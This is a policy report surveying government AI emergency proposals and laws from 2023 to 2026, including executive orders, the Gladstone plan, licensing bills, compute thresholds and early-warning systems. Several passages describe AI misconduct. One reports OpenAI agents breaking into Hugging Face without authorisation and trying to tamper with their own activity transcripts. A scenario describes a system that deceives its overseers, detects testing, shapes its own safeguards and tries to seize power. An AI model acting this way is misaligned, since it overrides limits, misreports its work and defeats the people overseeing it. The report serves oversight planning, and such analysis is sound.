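# Government Emergency Plans for Advanced AI: Proposals and Laws, 2023–2026

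## What an AI emergency plan contains

An AI emergency plan sets out how a government will learn that an AI system has become dangerous and what officials will do next. Researchers, think tanks, advocacy groups, AI companies and legislators have published such plans since 2023, most of them for the United States. The idea was tested in practice in June 2026, when a US order took two leading models offline worldwide.

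The plans concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models with a very large amount of compute, the computing power that AI chips supply, which analysts often measure in arithmetic operations or dollars. Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model, including someone who stole a copy of the weights.

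### The first two days

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists what the federal government should do within 48 hours if it learns that a company's newest system is speeding up AI research so fast that the company may soon lose control of it. The steps are to halt further development of the system, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. Securing the weights is urgent because nobody can recall copies once they have spread, and an order to the original developer would then achieve little.

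Each of these steps requires preparation. Officials need to know that the system exists, and they need an agreed standard for telling an emergency from an ordinary bad test result. They have to choose between suspending one training run and cutting off every customer. Whoever orders the halt needs legal power over a private company, and the company needs a shutdown capability, a tested technical means of stopping the model and cutting off its users. Because a halt that starts within hours begins before anyone has heard the company's side, someone must later check whether it was justified and decide when to lift it.

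Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, watched people attempt such a response without a plan. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played the senior members of the National Security Council. The players first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had launched it and were spreading through digital infrastructure around the world.

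The players in the role-play favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent, so their top priority was to find out quickly who or what was responsible. They also wanted a plan to find, track and shut down compromised systems, and they thought the United States had neither worked out such a plan nor built the tools to carry it out. Role-play is better at revealing missing tools than at predicting what real officials would decide.

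### The five parts of a plan

A complete plan has five parts: a way to detect an emergency, a trigger for government action, a set of escalating responses, an authority empowered to act, and a way to review and end the action.

A government can get information from company reports, official testing, inspectors, employees who come forward, or intelligence work. In the United States, the main official tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection still depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with limited outside checking. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use.

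A trigger is the fact or finding that permits or requires a government response. It can be an event, such as the theft of weights, or a capability threshold, meaning a level of measured ability at which added safeguards or government action apply. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when an AI system escaping control should set off an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a warning scale to help fill this gap. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use, Level 4 includes widespread incidents and measurable harm, and at Level 5 the mechanisms of control have failed and corrective measures do not work. Officials can easily defend a decision to act once harm is measurable, but by then it may be too late. Acting earlier, on a test score, would require them to justify a costly order with a prediction.

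Rungs are the steps in a graded response, from closer monitoring up to a halt. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses into three classes of severity. For a system working against its operators, the mildest class includes enhanced monitoring and isolation of the affected systems. The middle class extends to shutting down networks and denying the system compute. In the most severe class, governments shut down power and production and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. Few officials would authorise the most severe class on weak evidence, which is a good reason to have the milder ones ready.

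The authority is the person or body that may order a step. Many plans let it issue an emergency order, a binding government instruction to a developer that takes effect before a full hearing. But this power is of little use if warnings do not reach the authority. Wasil and colleagues describe a staffer who receives an alarming report and does not know whom to tell, and a senior official who hears such a report but lacks the background to see why it matters.

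Reviewing and ending emergency measures get the least attention. Wasil and colleagues divide preparedness into detection, escalation and response, and Somani and colleagues use nearly the same division, with containment and mitigation as the last element. Neither has a separate element for lifting the measures. Gruetzemacher points out a technical difficulty: if officials relax containment before they have removed the threat, they restore the conditions that made containment necessary. There is also a political difficulty. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that badly designed powers could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one.

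Planners took much of this anatomy from older fields:

- The White House pandemic preparedness office, as Akash Wasil describes it in the Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, runs drills, clarifies which agency does what and advises the President directly.
- Resident nuclear inspectors work on site at power plants, under a programme that the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, launched in 1978, a year before the Three Mile Island accident.
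- Cyber incident response, which according to Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents*, itself grew out of planning for hazards such as natural disasters, supplies a standard sequence of preparation, detection, containment, recovery and review.

The borrowing has limits because, as Wasil concedes, scientists understand biological agents far better than they understand frontier AI systems, and many of the most worrying AI systems do not exist yet.

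### Three kinds of emergency

The plans address three situations: harm in progress, a dangerous capability that has not yet harmed anyone, and a rapid gain in capability. Officials can observe different things in each.

Harm in progress is the easiest to recognise. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that it had found and contained an autonomous AI agent inside its infrastructure, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* recounts. The intrusion came from OpenAI, which, according to Chan and colleagues, had set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with their activity transcripts.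 The theft of a model's weights also counts as harm in progress, because the loss has already happened even if the thief has not yet used the model.

The worst case of harm in progress is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face intrusion fell well short of this definition, since the victim contained it. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

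Dangerous capabilities that have not yet harmed anyone are usually discovered in testing. In the Georgetown Security Studies Review, Wasil gives the example of the Department of Energy finding that a new system can meaningfully help someone develop novel weapons of mass destruction. In such a case, there is no victim and perhaps no broken law. Officials have a test result and a judgement about what people might do with the model, and a developer can dispute both.

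A rapid gain in capability would most likely come from automated AI research, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. Each improved system can then help build its successor. If this loop grows strong enough, it produces an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues define as AI compressing years of advances into months or less. They call the evidence that this could happen preliminary and sometimes mixed. They judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary level, though newer systems are probably getting close. Some plans address only this case, such as the Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, which proposes 23 measures.

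### Why a rapid gain is hard to see from outside

A company that automates its research uses its best systems in-house first. When a company releases a model, users report faults, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a system used only by the company's own staff generates none of these signals. Regulators cannot independently establish that such a system exists or what it can do, so they depend on what the company chooses to disclose.

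Internal systems are harder to assess than public releases, which give an evaluator a fixed version to test and a date to test it by. Staff can continually retrain internal systems on company data and connect them to other systems, so an assessment may soon be out of date. Internal systems also often have fewer safeguards than public versions and wider permissions, including permission to write experimental code and launch training runs. It is unclear whether companies test them as thoroughly as the models they sell, a concern that *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raised early.

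Even with full access, it would be hard to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the available data come from benchmarks, which mainly cover software engineering and may not reflect how much faster real research goes. It proposes that companies track measures such as how researchers spend their time, how spending is split between people and machines, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also finds a lack of real-time indicators that would give early warning, and says frontier developers are best placed to measure the first signs.

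Some developers do publish figures. According to Anthropic's own figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, AI did 1% of the company's research and development on its own in March 2026, with people supervising only in broad terms. By August the share was 26%. Outsiders know about this increase because the company chose to publish it. A duty to report incidents might not have revealed it, because unusually fast progress in research is not an incident.

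### The 2023 executive order

The United States began to build a channel for such information on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers. The Act, a Cold War law that gives the President powers over private industry for national defence, was then 73 years old, as Bloomberg Law noted in *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023).

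The text in the Federal Register (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to impose the reporting duty within 90 days. It covered "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that pose, or that someone could easily modify to pose, a serious risk to security, public health or the economy. The examples were help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control through deception. Developers had to report, on an ongoing basis:

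- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected them
- who owned and possessed the weights, and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour

Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting rules also covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

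Of the five parts of a plan, the order supplied little more than a way to find out about dangers, and even that had gaps. Wasil and colleagues observe that it did not require companies to run safety tests, and that a developer who noticed a worrying ability outside a formal test did not have to tell anyone. Developers who crossed the 10²⁶ threshold had to send reports, but this gave the government no power to stop anything. In the Georgetown Security Studies Review, Wasil asked what officials were supposed to do once a test showed cause for alarm, and found no answer in the order. It was also unclear which agency, if any, was responsible for handling loss of control.

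President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before anyone could build on the reporting duty. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists the order among 78 revocations and gives no reason specific to AI. It also directed senior White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

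Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 later restored some similar tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's approach as voluntary security oversight of advanced models, without licensing. California, New York and the European Union have made incident reports compulsory, but The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, points out that no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

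## The Gladstone plan and the first model bills of 2024

The 2023 executive order required companies to report on their largest models but gave officials no power to act on the reports. Four months later Gladstone, a small consultancy, sent the State Department a plan for a regulator that could refuse a company permission to train a model, and for emergency powers to stop work already under way. An advocacy group soon published a draft law built on the same idea, and the campaign group ControlAI proposed a similar licensing scheme. All three proposals used training compute to determine which models needed the government's permission.

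### The action plan

Gladstone AI, the consultancy, was a four-person company that briefs US officials on AI. It wrote the plan under a $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation wanted help deciding whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) drew on conversations with more than 200 people in government, industry and research. Its first page says that the views are the authors' own and not the US government's.

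The plan covers two dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and loss of control. It has five lines of effort:

- **Interim safeguards.** For the next one to three years, the executive branch would run an observatory to monitor advanced AI, impose temporary safety rules on developers, set up a task force to oversee those rules, and control the supply of advanced chips.
- **Preparedness.** Agencies would train officials, agree on a list of warning signs and write contingency plans for particular scenarios.
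- **Research.** The government would fund technical safety work and develop security standards.
- **Legislation.** Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to make rules and grant licences. It would also set civil and criminal liability and define emergency powers.
- **International agreements.** A new international agency would verify that countries keep to shared safeguards, and allies would jointly control the supply chain.

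The plan puts its emergency powers in the legislative stage, four or more years out. Until then, the government would have had to respond to an emergency under existing law. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) thought that the Defense Production Act, export rules and the President's powers over international commerce might give the government some of the authority it needed to oversee frontier models. They concluded that a full system for tracking and licensing those models would almost certainly need new legislation.

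In *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes proposed emergency powers that would let the government suspend a licence, order a company to halt certain capabilities or take precautions, and even impose a general moratorium. If the order later proved unjustified, the company could sue for its economic losses. Such lawsuits would not delay an urgent order, but the public would pay for false alarms.

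### Breakout time and the compute tiers

Harris and colleagues wanted regulators to work backwards from the time that emergency planners need. Their measure is the "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system that equals the current best. In their worked example, regulators aim for a breakout timeline of at least 18 months to match GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, under worst-case assumptions.

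A simplified calculation shows how such a target becomes a hardware limit. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, so a cluster would need to sustain roughly 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second to finish that training run in 18 months. A regulator who wanted 18 months' warning would therefore keep unlicensed clusters below that speed. If better algorithms later halved the operations needed, the same cluster would finish in nine months, and the regulator would have to halve the permitted speed to keep the same warning.

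The plan's example regime also sorts models into four tiers by the operations used to train them. Tier 1 holds everything below 10²³. The duties grow from there:

| Tier | Training operations | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | The developer must check the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam; 70% moves it to Tier 3 |
| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | The developer needs government permission to train and deploy the model, and must protect its weights |
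| 4 | Above 10²⁵ | Nobody may train the model for now, because of the risk of losing control |

These numbers drew more criticism than the structure. TIME reported that the ban might start just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. But Epoch AI's estimate put GPT-4 already in Tier 4, so the example would have outlawed training models that companies were already selling. Mowshowitz supported the tier system but thought licensing should start no lower than 10²⁵, and more likely at 10²⁶, and that 10²⁷ was the lowest realistic line for a ban.

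Gladstone replied in the comments that every number illustrated how to calculate consistent thresholds, and that the regulator should choose the real ones. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said people will treat any number in such a report as a proposal. Gladstone's reply also leaves officials without a recommended threshold, and the threshold determines whether the plan restrains a few future models or most of the industry.

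The penalties were also controversial. TIME reported that the plan urged authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible punishment. Edouard Harris, a co-author, told the magazine that he and his colleagues had spent a lot of time looking for a milder option. Harris argued that users can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model once they have its weights, and that the developer cannot take them back.

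### The Center for AI Policy's bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy organisation, turned the plan's legislative stage into a model bill, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024). CAIP put the bill online on March 11, the day Gladstone's plan became public. The bill would create an agency with almost the same name as the one in Gladstone's plan, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, under an administrator whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms.

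The bill has four tiers of concern, which Mowshowitz goes through section by section in *RTFB*. Models trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations start as low-concern and face no restrictions. Above that threshold, a model is medium-concern, and its developer must register the training plan in advance and test the model every month. If the model scores 80% on any of the listed benchmarks, the developer must stop training and report to the agency, because the model now counts as high-concern. A model is high-concern if it has at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or if it is at or very near the frontier. The bill gives the agency a year to define the fourth tier, extremely high-concern.

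A high-concern model needs separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights, and deployment. A substantial change to the model requires a new application. Three officials drawn at random judge each application within 60 days, and a rejected company can appeal to a board and then to the courts. The form for low-risk uses such as fraud detection is less than two pages long.

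Applicants for a training permit would have to submit a small emergency plan of their own. They would have to predict what the model will be able to do and explain how they would respond if it departed from the prediction, including by halting the run and telling the government. They would also have to plan against the model escaping during training. The agency would score these plans along with the applicant's resources and reputation. Mowshowitz objected that a company could spend heavily without knowing what score it needed, and that officials could use reputation to favour insiders.

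The emergency clause does not depend on compute at all. The President may declare an emergency over an AI-related risk to national security for up to a year, and only Congress can extend it. During that year the government may:

- suspend permits and stop work on frontier AI
- require safety precautions
- seize model weights and limit access to hardware
- impose a general moratorium
- take other steps, consistent with the law, that the administrator thinks necessary against an imminent major security risk

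Under the bill, anyone who ignores an emergency order and fails to take steps within their power to comply would commit a felony. Mowshowitz puts the prison terms for the bill's felonies at 10 to 25 years.

The administrator could also act before the President did, but the two sides disagreed about how long those powers would last. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, wrote in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the administrator alone could shut down the whole frontier industry for six months. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran CAIP and so spoke for the drafters, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval, which would still let one appointed official close the industry for those two months.

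Chilson objected that, after a presidential declaration, the administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software, post guards at facilities and draw on the FBI. He also objected that the bill would make it hard for later officials to loosen the agency's rules. Chilson said that permits would cover even weather forecasting, and Green-Lowe answered that the bill explicitly exempted such systems. Mowshowitz's reading fell between the two, since weather forecasting appears on the list for the short form. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the permit system an unconstitutional prior restraint.

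Mowshowitz defended the emergency clause by asking what critics would want a President to do about an imminent and catastrophic AI threat, if not order a shutdown. Waiting for Congress to pass a law would take too long. This is a good argument for having some such power, but it does not settle how long one official should hold it alone or whether it should extend to destroying property. Mowshowitz did side with Chilson on one provision, and wanted it deleted. It would have let the agency take a rule that Congress had rejected, change a single threshold or penalty by 20%, and reissue it.

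### ControlAI's licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) into an independent regulator. Commissioners from both parties would lead it, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The single administrator CAIP proposed could act faster, but a President could more easily use that agency for personal or partisan ends.

The regulator would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and to get one they would have to submit procedures for shutting down a system that posed an unacceptable risk. Cloud providers and data centres with a capacity above 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and verify their customers. An application licence would cover products built on a licensed model.

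The compute licence applies broadly. A data centre running at exactly 10¹⁷ operations a second would take more than three years to reach 10²⁵ operations, so the regulator would know about a facility long before it could secretly train a model that needed a licence.

ControlAI would also ban three capabilities at any level of compute: surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping designated environments, and improving or developing other AI systems. The last ban would be far more drastic now than when ControlAI proposed it, because it would interrupt routine work at Anthropic, where AI already does a sizeable share of the research.

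An AI Security Board of experts could order the shutdown of dangerous models or applications. The brief sets no time limit on such an order and describes no way to appeal it. CAIP's bill, though criticized, was more carefully drafted on both points.

### The case for and against compute

In 2024 compute had a practical advantage over every other trigger because officials could know how much a model would use before it existed. A developer discovers what a model can do only during or after training, but has to plan the size of the training run in advance. Large runs also need big data centres with thousands of specialised chips, which outsiders can count. The 2023 executive order had already used compute to decide who had to report. Compute thresholds also exempt small companies, whose models fall far below them.

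A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. As chips improve and companies buy more of them, ordinary commercial models cross it. One commenter on Mowshowitz's Gladstone post estimated that Meta could use 10²⁷ operations to train a single model within a year, using half the chips it expected to own, which is a hundred times the threshold for Gladstone's example ban. Better algorithms also let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, so dangerous models may eventually fall below the threshold.

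Harris and colleagues saw the second problem, warning that it "could ultimately become impractical" to contain advanced AI by controlling compute, as quoted in TIME. They suggested that the regulator explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this might hurt US companies and prove unworkable. Other commenters on the post said that regulators would rarely manage to tighten a threshold once they had set it, and that a legal limit on operations would itself push researchers to achieve more with fewer operations. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) likewise argues that more efficient training may make such thresholds unsustainable.

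Training compute also does not measure what happens after training. A developer can get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running thousands of copies on one problem. The OpenAI agents coordinated their break-in at Hugging Face while running, so a count of training operations would not have revealed it. A thief who copies a model's weights also does not need a training run. CAIP's draft counted only the final training run. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the compute used to run the model.

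Compute is therefore more useful for deciding which developers to license and inspect than for detecting an emergency, since crossing 10²⁵ operations does not mean that anything has gone wrong. The drafters partly allowed for this. CAIP added benchmark scores and left the declaration of an emergency to the President's judgement, and ControlAI's bans apply below its licensing threshold.

Training compute is still the most common way for laws to define a frontier model, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, and the European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Some later drafts use dollar thresholds instead. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training compute cost more than $100 million. The Center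 for AI Policy (2025) made a similar change in its revised bill, which exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. A spending threshold keeps the law aimed at the richest developers as chips get cheaper, but it doesn't address dangerous models that are inexpensive to train.

### Reception in Washington

A State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the Gladstone plan but stressed that it did not represent the government's views, as Egan reported in *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*. A White House spokesperson pointed to the 2023 executive order and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. The State Department did not answer when TIME asked whether it had decided to add AI to the risks it monitors.

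Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban training above a compute limit without some outside shock. He pointed out that US policy had used compute thresholds to require transparency, never to cap training. He also asked whether a ban on publishing weights would simply move open-source developers to Europe. In TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024), the data scientist David Bader found a lot of hype in the report but also many real threats.

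Some of the scepticism concerned the evidence. Gladstone had asked staff at frontier companies to estimate the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. The report called these estimates informal and probably biased. Mowshowitz, who shared the authors' worries, thought the report would not persuade an informed sceptic. It quoted a few alarmed employees without saying how many of the 200 people consulted agreed with them.

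CAIP's bill had no congressional sponsor when Chilson criticised it in mid-2024. By July, CAIP had turned to a narrower agenda, citing the short congressional calendar and the coming election. *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) covers cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection.

The closest successor in Congress was the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced that December. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) summarises it as creating an office to review models for national security risks and prohibiting the deployment of risky ones. The senators put the office inside the Commerce Department rather than in a new agency. *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* described it as the first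 federal bill to provide robust oversight of frontier AI. The bill focused on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and did not include loss of control. It lapsed without becoming law.

CAIP revised its draft in April 2025. The new version included the $1 billion exemption and required independent auditors to certify a model's safeguards before the agency could permit its deployment. It kept the emergency powers and added compensation for innocent parties.

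## A scenario-based plan for detection and the first 48 hours

Licensing laws take years to pass, and an emergency could come first. In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues examined the US government's existing ability to detect and respond to an AI emergency. They based their plan on three imagined emergencies, and the 48-hour response is one part of it.

For each emergency they name a threat, write a plausible story in which it happens, list the ways officials could find out and the actions open to them, and then look for gaps. The stories rest on five assumptions:

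- AI progress could speed up sharply once AI systems do AI research.
- AI systems could develop dangerous capabilities.
- The most powerful systems could be agents that pursue goals.
- Capabilities could grow faster than methods of control.
- Developers may be unable to determine which goals their systems acquire.

Wasil and colleagues ask readers only to accept that these assumptions are plausible, so officials can start preparing before experts agree on the odds. The method can reveal a gap in the government's defences, but officials can't use it to decide how much money or disruption closing the gap is worth, because that depends on probabilities the method doesn't estimate.

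### Research at ten times the speed

In the first scenario, a leading AI company's previous models matched human experts on every software engineering benchmark that existed in 2024 and made the company's research two to three times faster. Early estimates suggest that a new model, still under development, makes research ten times faster.

The company wants to stay ahead of its rivals. Most employees expect to solve safety problems by trial and error, while a few are extremely worried. Some see a danger to national security but don't know which official to call or whether anyone would take them seriously. Officials in Washington have heard of intelligence explosions but worry more about China and about people misusing AI.

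Tests then show that the new system can find flaws in the software that contains it and is close to reliably deceiving the scientists who oversee it. It can tell when someone is testing it, which casts doubt on any later results. The safety team fears it may soon copy itself to a remote data centre. In daily work it generally behaves like a helpful assistant, but the evaluators don't believe they could tell if it were planning to deceive them. It proposes improvements to its own containment, and the scientists can't always work out why these should help.

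The safety team asks the company's leaders to slow or pause the research until oversight catches up. They refuse, arguing that they need their best system running at full speed to solve the problem of control before a less careful company builds something equally powerful. They have a point, since a pause at one company wouldn't stop the others, but their strategy relies on a system that the safety team doesn't trust.

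The company then runs thousands of experiments that fewer and fewer of its researchers understand. Some staff still approve the system's suggestions but have no time to check them. Within a few days to a few months, the system far surpasses the best human scientists, and earlier versions of it have designed most of its safeguards. It persuades executives to give it more compute and deploy it more widely, and eventually it tries to take power. Wasil and colleagues describe one way it might do this, involving engineered pandemics, but call that path quite unlikely. Their plan doesn't depend on it, because they want the government to step in before the explosive growth begins.

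### A theft and a release

The second scenario illustrates why a pause gives little protection if the weights are not secure. A company with an equally powerful system does stop development, planning to spend at least a few months on safeguards. During the pause, a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones. The state may lose control of the model, or keep control and use it for cyber and military attacks.

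In the third scenario, a company's executives think the dangers of AI are overblown and plan to publish a model's weights. Tests show that the model could help someone make biological weapons, so engineers add safeguards. Some of the company's scientists fear that users will get around the safeguards, but the executives overrule them. Within a few months of the release, someone finds a cheap way to bypass them. The model can then help people design pathogens that the usual screening of DNA orders would probably miss. Officials understand the threat fairly well beforehand because government scientists have been studying it, but they have little idea how to intervene.

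The plan describes how to prevent both of these emergencies but offers almost no response to them, because nobody can recall the weights once they are stolen or released. To prevent a theft, the government could lock down the data centre, disrupt the attacker's operations, or move the most dangerous research into a national laboratory with isolated computers and security clearances. To prevent a dangerous release, it could forbid publication or require the developer to show that the risk is acceptably low. The 48-hour response is therefore written for the first scenario, in which one company still holds the only copy of the model.

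### Finding out in time

Wasil and colleagues' first recommendation is that a government agency interview researchers at the top three to five AI developers, perhaps every month. Researchers often notice a new ability before anyone has designed a test for it. The agency would ask about the models' most impressive and most worrying capabilities, how much AI is speeding up research, and the company's safety plans and culture. Nuclear and aviation regulators already hold similar interviews.

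Interviewing researchers and engineers about AI risks is practical. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with participants who included research scientists at frontier companies. The interviews covered automated research, company decisions and possible red lines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's safety framework, under which the chipmaker interviews its engineers to pick up early signs of risk.

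Official interviews would be harder, though. The researchers promised anonymity and had no power over anyone's project, but employees have a reason to be less frank with officials if they think their answers could lead the government to halt their company's main project. A monthly schedule may also be too slow, because a company working at ten times the normal speed makes ten months of normal progress between interviews.

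The plan has four other sources of warning. Official testers could measure the system directly, but only if the company chose to give them the internal version without its safeguards. Companies could file formal reports, which Wasil and colleagues suggest expanding to include a model's predicted capabilities and the developer's means of shutting it down. Whistleblowers could call a hotline, provided its staff could recognise an AI emergency. Officials could watch public sources such as online forums and signs of rapid hardware purchases, though these reveal little about a system a company keeps internal.

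The plan would also place auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They would attend meetings, interview staff and see security-relevant information. In the first scenario, an auditor could have told Washington that the company's leaders had refused to pause, but could not have overruled them. In 2026, AI companies and members of Congress returned to the idea of embedded evaluators.

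### After the halt

Wasil and colleagues plan a halt, secured weights and an expert meeting for the first 48 hours, but only speculate about the weeks to years that follow. They expect the government to decide that the technology is too dangerous for private companies, and probably to nationalise its development. If China agreed to limits that both sides could verify, it and the United States might sign a treaty or even join a single international project. Otherwise the United States might run its own project and restrict China's access to compute and research ideas. The resulting race would create much the same pressure under which the scenario's fictional company refused to pause, and they warn that it might leave scientists too little time to make the systems safe.

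The plan names no law under which officials could order the halt. Its conclusion acknowledges that, before an emergency, the government may need this authority, the locations of major data centres and the ability to shut one down quickly, but it leaves these questions to future work. Officials following the plan could spend much of the 48 hours working out whether they can legally order the halt.

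Wasil and colleagues also leave the trigger undefined, suggesting that the government identify "red lines" when it writes detailed plans. Their first scenario shows how hard that would be. Officials could act when research runs two to three times faster, but at that point the company might just be very productive. They could wait for the estimate of a tenfold speedup, but that estimate is preliminary. They could also wait for tests showing that the system can nearly deceive its overseers, but those come not long before the company loses control.

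The plan also includes almost no measures between monitoring and a halt, and it gives a company no way to show that the alarm was false and resume its work.

Wasil and colleagues argue that the government can invest in preparedness without affecting innovation. This is true of hotlines, drills and briefings, but not of two other measures they suggest: halting a company's most important project and making a developer keep its weights in an isolated data centre.

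### Sending warnings to the agencies that can act

The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* concentrates on what happens after someone raises a warning. This memo by a Washington policy organisation condenses a longer study, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which drew on interviews with 66 experts. The proposed reporting system comes from cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw are expected to tell those who can fix it before telling the public. "Finders", such as company staff and outside testers, report a dangerous capability to a coordinator. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes them to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can respond to the danger.

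The memo gives the coordinator's job to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which already received reports under the 2023 executive order. The new office would cost about $8 million a year and handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Reporting would be mandatory for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that officials could later change. A report would cover the tests on the model, their results, the planned safeguards and the compute used. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because thieves could use these to build a competing system.

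*Coordinated Disclosure* also explains why people who find a dangerous capability may keep quiet. Companies fear that officials will leak their trade secrets. Testers who get a model to produce nuclear secrets could face criminal penalties for receiving them, and many employees have signed non-disclosure agreements. The Federation therefore proposes exempting some reported information from freedom-of-information requests and protecting whistleblowers.

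A different agency would lead on each kind of danger, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear weapons. If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the President and the National Security Council would take over. In the memo's example, a company finds that its model can discover and exploit software flaws on its own. The coordinator sends the company's report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which confirms that the model can do this. CISA then contracts with the company to use the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, so that operators can fix them before an attacker has a similar model.

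The longer study supplies many of the intermediate steps missing from Wasil and colleagues' plan. The government could order tests of comparable models, compel a developer to tighten its security, or ask DNA synthesis companies to screen orders better. Developers could restrict who uses a model, how often and for what, and cloud providers could refuse to run it. Officials in the first scenario could have tried some of these steps when research was only two to three times faster. But the study doesn't specify which steps fit which findings. The Federation says its plan puts no restrictions on how companies operate, so officials would need separate legal powers for the compulsory steps.

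The design is weakest on loss of control, for which no existing agency is clearly responsible. The memo would have the body now called CAISI lead on any danger that doesn't clearly belong to another agency. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests that the developer may be the main responder, by quickly containing or decommissioning the model. But in Wasil and colleagues' first scenario, the developer's leaders refuse to slow down.

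Several experts interviewed for the study also warned that a system built to catch sudden jumps could miss a danger that grows gradually. The Federation compares the first version of its system to a fire alarm, and says the government could move to continuous monitoring once it had firmer evidence that models threatened national security.

### What the government has adopted

Wasil and colleagues make ten recommendations:

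1. Interview developers' staff regularly.
2. Staff a hotline with people trained to recognise AI emergencies.
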